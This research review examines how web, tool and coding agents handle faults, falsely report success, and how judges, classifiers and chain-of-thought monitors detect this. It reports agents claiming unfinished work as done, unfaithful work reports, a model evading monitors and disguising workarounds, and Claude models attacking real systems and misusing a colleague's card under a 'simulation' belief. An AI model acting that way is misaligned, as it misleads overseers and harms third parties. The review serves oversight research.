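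These experiments show that an ordinary error page could make an agent built on GPT-4o fail, and that adding a sentence to its instructions did not reliably fix this. They are weak evidence about current agents. The WebArena agent solved only one task in eight even when no faults were introduced. The limits of 20 to 30 steps also left little room for recovery, since each refresh uses up a step. On REAL and WebVoyager, a language model judged the outcome and may have misjudged some runs.

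### Faults in tool calls

Agents that call software tools directly seem to lose much less from errors they can see. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or ordering a product, with simulated tools. In the experiments on individual fault types, agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals due to too many requests).

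The data don't establish a ranking of faults, though Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. Each figure comes from 80 runs, and the gap between rate limits and timeouts is only four runs. His observation that agents gave up after a rate limit when they could have retried is plausible. The data also don't firmly show that simple agents recover better than ones that first write a reflection on what went wrong. The simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting ones from 35 of 52, a difference that chance could explain.

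The study's best-known result, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the instructions, not from faults. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that ReliabilityBench covers only two models and short tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues' results on tool faults support the same conclusion. A tool usually returns an explicit error that the agent can respond to, whereas a web agent has to work out from the page whether anything went wrong. This may explain why the tool results look so much better than the website results, though no study here compared the same models and tasks in both settings.

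### Redesigned pages

BreakingWeb provides little evidence about redesigned pages, which agents are supposed to handle better than scripts, because fewer than 5% of its injected changes act on the page itself. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests redesigns by rebuilding each of its websites in six versions, with designs from different eras of the internet. It sets the same 231 goals across all six versions, making 1,386 tasks.

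The open-source agents in TimeWarp adapted less well than advocates of agents usually assume. Those that worked from images were more vulnerable to design changes than those that worked from text. Agents given extra training on the sites did not carry their skills over to new versions. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting agents to unfamiliar pages, notes that text-based agents in TimeWarp also became brittle after training on a single version. If a vendor trained its agent on the wholesaler's current site, the agent might therefore perform better tonight but worse after a redesign.

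Six designs from different eras differ in many ways at once, so a failure on one does not show which feature caused it. *WebPageBench* (2026) makes a more precise comparison with 87 variants of 25 tasks, 82 of which change exactly one control on the page and keep the instruction the same. It determines success from events that the page emits and records the agent's claim of completion separately. If the wholesaler replaced one menu, a vendor could use this kind of test to find out whether that menu was the problem.

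### Failures on live websites

Live websites expose agents to faults that nobody designed, but they make the causes of failure harder to isolate. Han reviewed his 100 local tasks and found that his agent had answered about 55 correctly in at least one run. His network could not reach 16 sites, and in 13 tasks the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The agent or its design was the obstacle in only about 13 tasks, for example because it could not operate an embedded chart. These groups overlap slightly. A plain success rate would have counted the unreachable sites and the reference-answer problems as agent failures too.

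Han also tried several ways of handling unresponsive pages. After each action without a visible effect, the harness told the model that nothing had changed. In ten tasks where the agent had been stuck, it acknowledged these notes in its reasoning but kept repeating itself. It solved none of the ten and used the same total of 400 steps as before. An automatic stop after six steps without a change rescued no tasks and ended one that would have succeeded. A limited reload command did better, recovering two of the five tasks in which the agent used it.

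Han's tests all used one model and small samples. Still, the model's failure to act on relevant advice in the notes fits BreakingWeb's result that agents finished without checking even though their instructions told them to check.

### Step limits and artificial faults

Step limits could make an agent look less able to recover than it is, but this effect was small in BreakingWeb. Its limit of 40 actions stopped only 27 of 3,114 runs on the altered sites and the same number on the normal ones. When the researchers repeated 36 failed Opus 4.7 runs with more actions and time, 28 still failed. The other eight were split equally between normal and altered sites, so the gap between the two did not change. The limit mattered more on Han's live sites, where doubling it from 40 to 80 raised the number of tasks solved from at most one of eight to four.

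The frequency of faults is a more serious obstacle to applying these numbers in production. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that work on computer networks, deliberately sets its fault rate above realistic levels. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each step its own chance of a fault. At 10% per step, an agent that took thirty steps would have a 96% chance of meeting at least one fault (1 − 0.9³⁰). Such rates help researchers compare systems by producing many failures quickly, but they do not show how often a real website fails.

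If *f* is an agent's failure rate on a normal site, *d* the extra failures on an altered one, and *q* the share of nights on which the site misbehaves, then the overall failure rate is

*f* + *q* × *d*

For Gemini 3.1 Pro in BreakingWeb, *f* is 27.9% and *d* is 27.6 points. If the site misbehaved in similar ways on one night in fifty, the overall failure rate would be 28.5%, and most failures would happen on nights when the website worked perfectly. The shop's order is probably easier than BreakingWeb's average task, so its *f* may be much lower. None of these studies measured *q*. The wholesaler's faults may also differ from the ones in the test. BreakingWeb's software can simulate rate limits and expired sign-ins, but its 519 pairs include neither, and an expired sign-in is one of the faults the shop should most expect.

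These results don't clearly predict how models released since the tests will do. In BreakingWeb, the agent that did best on normal sites lost the most points when sites broke, but it lost a smaller share of the tasks it could solve than the weakest agent did. Better models may therefore recover more often and still do much worse on broken sites than on normal ones, but the test would have to be repeated with newer models to find out.

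An operator can rely more on the causes that such tests reveal if the tests also record what information the agent had. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent saw different information. One agent might open the order list, see that the order is missing and still report success, while another might never open the list. A better model might help the first agent, but the second mainly needs a harness that opens the list.

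Researchers can also test the harness without involving the model's judgment. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the model's proposed actions before the trials begin, then injects faults and examines the effect on the target database. The shop's vendor could do the same with a recorded paint order on a test site. In separate trials, it could cut the connection before the order arrives, after the site has stored it and during the read-back, then count the orders in the database. If the harness leaves two orders in any of these cases, a better model will not necessarily prevent the duplicate.

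## Experiments on false reports of success and on automatic monitors

If the agent's browser crashes at 2:05, the trace contains an error, and an alert can wake the owner while she still has four hours to order another way. A false report of success leaves no such error, so a monitor has to distinguish it from a true report that ends in almost the same words. BreakingWeb showed how often agents report unfinished tasks as finished. Other experiments test whether software can detect such runs from their traces.

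### False success in customer service and personal apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer service test, and 1,879 runs of AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated email, payment and music apps. All of these agents called the company's or app's functions directly instead of using a browser.

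τ²-bench compares the final state of the database with the state the task requires, and 1,730 of the runs failed this test. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using two lists of phrases. Phrases like "has been processed" made a run a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a person made it an honest failure. Runs that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. In a sample of 200 runs, human labels agreed with the phrase lists 91.5% of the time.

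| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check whether a repair worked. A customer who answers "it still doesn't work" probably prevents some false successes. But telecom is a single domain with only 15 cases, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too, so Advani treats the benefit of independent checking as a hypothesis.

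The share of false successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, and in its false successes it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In AppWorld, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, so no phrase lists are needed. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", and left out 3,120 runs that ended without either word. All 1,879 remaining runs had failed, and the agents had marked 1,425 of them, or 75.8%, as successes. This share applies only to failures in which the agent gave a verdict, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. The share was lower for tasks in the Amazon app (65%) than in the Spotify app (95%). Advani suggests that a failure is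 harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change such as an order.

### Language models and simple classifiers as monitors

Advani then tested whether monitors could detect the false successes. Each monitor gives every run a suspicion score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true success. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three true successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, and it does not determine the score at which an operator should raise an alert.

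Advani tested five language models as judges on τ²-bench, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and varied their instructions, for example by adding a checklist or removing the agent's closing message. The best result was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Also giving Sonnet the full task specification did not improve its result, which was 0.63. The judges seem to have trusted confident language. They consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although every run in both groups had failed.

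Simple classifiers did better. They count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to those that occur in few runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones point to a false success. On τ²-bench tasks not in the training data, they reached about 0.83. Classifying a run takes them about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The AppWorld results are less useful to an operator, who needs to tell false successes from true ones, because the test compared false successes with honest failures. Advani reports 0.95 for a classifier that read the sequence of API calls and at most 0.54 for the judges. Since both groups of runs had failed, a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure with equal confidence would score 0.5.

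Another risk is that the τ²-bench classifiers simply learned the phrase lists used to assign the labels. When Advani removed the closing message from the training data, the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924, so the rest of the run must also contain clues. However, the same tasks could appear in both training and testing in that check, and the results for new conditions varied more.

| What was new in the test | AUROC on τ²-bench |
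|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.83–0.85 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.90–0.91 |
| The domain (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.66–0.70 |
| The domain, after 50–100 labelled examples of each kind | 0.79–0.83 |
| Model generation (trained on runs from 2024) | 0.68–0.73 |

The fourth row is a problem for a small operator. If the shop's agent falsely reported success on one night in a hundred, the shop would need almost 14 years to collect 50 false reports. A vendor with thousands of customers could collect them much faster, provided someone checked enough orders to find them.

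One of the paper's main comparisons is doubtful because the classifier and the best judge appear to have been tested on data with very different shares of false successes. Advani reports that, with a tenth of all runs flagged, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. About half of the classifier's flags were correct, compared with 58% of the judge's. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The classifier still appears better on AUROC, which does not depend on that share, but the reported figures do not support the claim that it finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review.

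### False reports by desktop and coding agents

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher proportion of silent failures, in which the system reports completion although the answer or the resulting state is wrong. The study tested ParaGUI, a system that clicks and types on desktop computers, on 233 tasks in browsers, office programs and files. One model plans the work and divides it among up to five others, each with its own desktop. Of ParaGUI's 125 failures, 111 were silent. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of steps.

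If all 108 successful runs also ended with a report of completion, 51% of ParaGUI's completion reports were false. Some of these tasks only required answering a question, so the silent failures include wrong answers as well as changes the agent did not make.

The researchers went through the 111 cases by hand to find the main cause of each:

- In 59, a worker made a mistake on its part of the task, such as misreading a value or clicking in the wrong place.
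- In 33, the planner divided the task badly or combined correct results wrongly.
- In 19, a worker claimed success on a part it had not solved.

The planner receives the workers' written summaries but no screenshots, so it cannot verify their claims. In one case all four workers reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files failed the check. A second agent that reads only the first agent's report would protect the shop no better than this planner.

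Agents can also misjudge their progress partway through a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents on τ²-bench to end each message with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the test environment and checking its state.

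GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave a correct tag in over 90% of messages before they acted and almost 90% after the task was complete, but in only 6% to 12% of messages in between. Most of the wrong tags named a stage that the task had already passed. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task tags were all correct, but only 48% of its tags after completion were, and the rest named an earlier stage. Reporting an earlier stage is usually safer than falsely reporting success, although an agent that treats a completed paint order as unfinished might place it again.

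These figures for Astra come from a second analysis. Astra originally scored zero at every stage because it wrapped its replies in a data format that the researchers' strict parser rejected. A monitor that depends on such tags could fail in the same way after a model update.

In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, the share of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was equally unfinished with and without these changes. The researchers made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A wholesaler's page that mentions a delivery partner might have a similar effect on the shop's agent, but nobody has tested this.

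Coding agents often leave enough records for someone to check a report claim by claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers this way and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

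The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. Similarly, the shop's agent might order the right paint but send it to an old delivery address. A monitor that only looks for signs of activity would accept that order.

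Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Specific instructions clearly helped, though the same team designed the detector and the rules for labelling claims. The detector could also look up file contents and test results, while a web agent's trace may lack the evidence needed to refute a claim.

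### Judges and verifiers on web tasks

Researchers who test web agents on live sites use automatic judges because reviewing every run by hand is slow. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such judges with expert labels on 1,302 web agent runs from five existing benchmarks. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge accepted as successes had failed. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

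Some of the judges' errors came from the agent's own text. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge accepted the purchase as complete.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) developed WebJudge to judge agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. WebJudge lists the task's key requirements, picks the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the history of actions. It leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent could have made it up. WebJudge agreed with people in about 85% of cases. *StructAgent* (2026) used the same method with a newer model, which agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs, accepting 7 failed runs and rejecting 14 successful ones.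 The paper reports the 7 accepted failures as 4.7%, but this is their share of all runs rather than of failed runs. If 50 of the 150 runs had failed, for example, the judge would have missed 14% of the failures.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Its Universal Verifier first writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then finds the best screenshots for each criterion and prioritises them over the agent's claims. A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the basket. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

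The researchers tested it and two older judges on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 runs labelled by annotators at an outside company, Browserbase. In each table cell, the first number is for the researchers' own set and the second is for the Browserbase set.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted as successes | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
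| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The third column shows what researchers call the false-positive rate. For an operator looking for failures, the runs counted there are misses, and the rejected successes in the last column are false alarms. With a newer model, both older judges missed fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier missed far fewer failures but rejected almost a third of the successes. Its 8% on the outside set is the fairer figure, because the researchers had used the other set to develop it.

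Part of the remaining error comes from the human annotators. The verifier agreed with the outside labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. After the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked some failures, although a persuasive explanation could also have swayed them. Rosset and colleagues also applied their own standard to 30 runs that the experts in Lù and colleagues' study had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures.

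### Why web judges look better than Advani's

Agreement of 85% and an AUROC of 0.64 can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, fails openly in 30 and falsely reports success in 20. A judge that accepts every report from the agent would be right in 80 runs without catching a single false success. Advani's main test leaves out open failures, which are easy to detect. The web studies include them, so the verifier's 92% detection rate on the outside set may be lower for false successes alone.

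The studies also differ in how they establish whether a run succeeded. τ²-bench uses the database. The human labels for the web verifiers come mainly from records of the run, which can mislead both people and judges. If a shop displays "Order placed" and its server then drops the order, an annotator and a judge may both call the run a success, and the study counts this as agreement.

Better evidence and methods probably explain some of the difference too. Advani's judges read conversations and function calls, while the web judges saw screenshots of the resulting pages. The Universal Verifier also uses a newer model and breaks the decision into many small checks. No study covered here has tested it on Advani's cases, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

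### How many alerts are real

A monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare false successes are. Suppose a vendor's agents report success in 9,500 runs, of which 9,000 are true successes and 500 are false. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 400 of the false successes and 900 of the true ones. Of these 1,300 flags, 31% are correct, and the monitor misses the other 100 false successes. Checking all the flags at two minutes each takes about 43 hours.

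In general, with *T* true and *F* false successes, a recall of *r* and a false-alarm rate of *a*, the share of flags that are real is

*rF* / (*rF* + *aT*)

The next table applies published results to the same 9,500 runs. The rates for the two web judges come from the outside set and include open failures, so they probably overstate the judges' performance. The false-alarm rate for Advani's classifier follows from its reported precision and recall when it flags a tenth of runs.

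| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 10% | 1,300 | 400 | 100 |
| Advani's classifier | 72% | 5.4% | 846 | 360 | 140 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 60% | 12% | 1,380 | 300 | 200 |
| Universal Verifier | 92% | 31% | 3,250 | 460 | 40 |

The Universal Verifier misses the fewest false reports of success, but it flags a third of runs for a person to check. That might be worthwhile for special-colour paint, where one mistake is expensive, but is unlikely to be for screws.

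Flags become much less informative as agents improve. If only 10 of the 9,500 reports were false, the monitor in the example would raise 957 flags, of which 8 would be correct. A reviewer who finds 118 false alarms for every real problem will probably start to dismiss flags without checking them.

The operator also needs to know the monitor's recall, both to judge the monitor and to correct a failure rate for the failures it missed. Recall cannot be estimated from the flagged runs alone. In the example, 100 false successes remain among the 8,200 unflagged runs, or 1.2%. A thorough check of 300 unflagged runs chosen at random would find about four, enough for a rough estimate. The reviewers need better evidence than the monitor had, or they will miss the same failures.

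### Checking the state instead of the text

That better evidence is usually the state of the website. On artificial test sites, *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares the database before and after an agent's run, row by row, and uses a language model to judge whether the difference matches the intended change "and nothing else". This would catch both a missing order and an unrequested second one. The paper reports fewer labelling errors with this method than with the Universal Verifier, which it uses on live websites.

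Checks of the state can also be wrong, usually because of the rule for what counts as success:

- *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the scripts that check results in OSWorld, a test of desktop agents. Every run the scripts accepted was a real success. But two reviewers found 37 and 35 successful runs that the scripts had rejected, and agreed on 34 of them. Some tasks had several valid solutions, and others had unclear instructions.
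- In *SCALECUA* (2026), which generates tasks together with programs to check them, the programs agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs.
- The rule-based checks in Lù and colleagues' study, which use the page or the agent's answer as well as the state, recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it expected only the name.

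The shop's read-back is an easier task. Software only has to compare the product, quantity and order reference with the wholesaler's list and report anything else that appeared overnight. This comparison is likely to be more reliable than any judge in the tables above.

Many operators cannot make such a comparison:

- **No record to open.** Some contact and complaint forms lead only to a thank-you page, and a guest order may not appear in any account.
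- **No permission.** An account may be allowed to submit an application but not to view it afterwards.
- **State held elsewhere.** The shop's site may show a refund as sent, but only the bank knows whether it arrived.
- **State that changes later.** A site may cancel an order after it has appeared in the list.

In these cases, the operator can look for evidence that arrives by another route, such as a confirmation email in a mailbox the agent cannot write to, a bank statement or a phone call. But an email often confirms only that the site received a request, and a bank statement may arrive days after the goods. If none of these is available in time, a monitor that reads the trace is the best remaining option, and it should flag actions more readily when they are expensive or hard to reverse. In the paint example, the software could check the wholesaler's list at 2:10 and again at 5:30. The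 second check would catch a later cancellation and leave the owner half an hour to phone.

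## Whether the decision log explains what the agent did

If the 5:30 check of the wholesaler's list finds gloss paint where the shop needed matt, the owner knows that the order is wrong but not why. She needs the reason to decide whether to reword her instructions, complain to the vendor or stop using the agent for paint. The obvious place to look is the decision log, which may contain three different things:

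- **The action.** The harness recorded a click that put 40 tins of white gloss in the basket.
- **Reasoning text from before the action.** The model wrote: "The list asks for white paint. Gloss is the usual choice."
- **An explanation from afterwards.** When the owner asks at eight why it chose gloss, the model answers that matt was out of stock.

A reviewer can check the agent's action against the browser's network traffic, and its explanation against the screenshot, which may contradict it. The explanation cannot have guided the click, because the model produced it only when asked afterwards. The model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, came before the click, but that does not show that it caused the click.

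The shop owner may not get the original reasoning text. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) say developers hesitate to release it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. If the vendor's log has only a summary, the owner also has to trust whatever wrote the summary.

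### How researchers test stated reasons

Reasoning text is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that actually produced the answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Since that process is hard to read directly, researchers usually change something and watch how the model's behaviour responds. The best-known test uses a planted hint:

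1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a note that an expert favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers switch to C when the hint is added, and the model mentions the hint in 8 of those cases, or 20%. Some answers would have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If repeating the question without the hint moves 5 answers to C, the hint accounts for only about 35 of the switches, and the mention rate is closer to 23%.

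A vendor could test the agent's stated reasons on a copy of an online shop by putting a "Bestseller" badge on one of two equivalent paints and moving the badge between runs. If the agent picks whichever paint has the badge but writes each time that the chosen paint covers better, its stated reason is not the real one.

Hints expose only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman distinguish three, each of which needs its own test.

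| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write at length to reach its answer, but the words do not describe how it gets there | Cut or alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text and see whether performance drops |

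In tests of the second kind, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models in these tests could still reach the correct answer. An inserted mistake would have led to a wrong answer if the model had relied on that step.

The same paper reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who say such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection matters most when a model passes, because a model that mentions every planted hint could still choose paint for a reason nobody thought to plant.

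### Results from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an influential hint study in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models in the study disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Those models are now well out of date.

The same paper cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Young tested different models, so the higher range does not show that any one model has improved. The paper also includes a 2026 result in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged. An operator therefore cannot judge the quality of the reasons in the log from a vendor's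 success rate.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the shop's agent behaved like this, the log would mention a misleading banner but not the leftover note that led it to the right product. The owner would have no warning that the agent's success depended on the note.

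Current commercial models still produce some unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman find it consistently in Anthropic's own audits, though less of it in the company's more powerful models. They also find that none of the three leading developers publishes results for all three kinds of test.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An operator may care more about whether someone reading the agent's stated reasons would notice trouble, a property called monitorability, than about whether those reasons are complete. If a coding agent writes "the tests won't check this" and then breaks a rule, a monitor can catch it, whatever else influenced the decision. *Lie to Me* also cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

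OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest flagship model, reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer, which theorem it had used, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

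The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under three conditions.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Lower score at most lengths, with a smaller gap when Astra reasoned at length |
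| Actions and outputs | Higher score |
| Both | Lower score at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra's written reasoning being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. In separate tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors when it was instructed to avoid detection.

In a few tests the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one test using health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. Its final answers still acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The final report can therefore disclose an influence that the reasoning text omits, so a monitor should read both.

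On coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often presented such a workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. But a shop that searches its logs for words like "bypass" could find fewer problems after a model update even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

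OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who upgrades might therefore see fewer bad actions but find the remaining ones harder to explain. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its reasoning is still legible. The shop's vendor could track the average length of reasoning before each state-changing action and treat a sudden drop after an update as a loss of evidence.

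### An explanation that Anthropic revised

In 2026 Anthropic learned how misleading reasoning text can be when it investigated its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

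Anthropic said that Claude had acted under a "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up, not in what the models were inclined to do.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed this explanation. It now thinks biased reasoning led Claude to treat the real internet as a simulation, "despite considerable evidence to the contrary". The company regrets making "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

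In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. To test this statement, Anthropic showed parts of the record to fresh copies of the model and restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the model recognised evidence of a real system during the run | About 1% of the evidence |
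| How often fresh copies did so when they saw each piece separately | 79% |
| Signs of the real internet added just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |

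The third result is the strongest evidence against the original explanation. If the model had acted only because it thought the target was fake, it should have acted less often once it wrote that the target might be real. The experiment resembles a planted-hint test, but it measures an agent's actions instead of its quiz answers.

None of this proves that the model lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak signs of unstated doubt, but the company warns that one of them can invent explanations. Anthropic's new explanation, bias and recklessness, is better supported than its first but is still an interpretation. The first, simpler explanation persists in the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, states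 that "the model believed it".

Questioning the models afterwards did not settle the matter, because their answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question promised that the answer would stay private. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When researchers asked whether the attack was authorised, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Similarly, the shop's owner could get opposite answers about the gloss paint depending on how she phrased her question.

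The reasoning text also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning text, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. The reasoning text helped in the incident with an unreleased research model, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

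An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning text and once without, and review the agent's run if either version flags it. This would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 10% of good runs, the two together wrongly flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how often they flag the same runs.

The shop's agent is in a very different position from a model told to hack a target, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a milder form appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks on computer screens, where the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by writing that the environment was simulated. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's card, without clear permission, because "it's a sandbox anyway". It was in a sandbox, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice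 in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. An agent that made this assumption on the wholesaler's live site would spend real money.

### Locating the decisive error

Another problem with a long trace is finding the step where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of this that uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the decisive error, and automated methods then had to find both.

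*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports best results of 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, with some methods doing worse than random guessing. Even the best method therefore chose the wrong step about six times out of seven. Newer models may do better, but the shop has only one agent, so it needs to identify only the step, which is the harder task.

The methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together. On one group of logs, all three methods tested agreed with the experts about which agent made the most decisive errors. A vendor could use such totals to decide which component to repair first, but not to settle a dispute over a single order.

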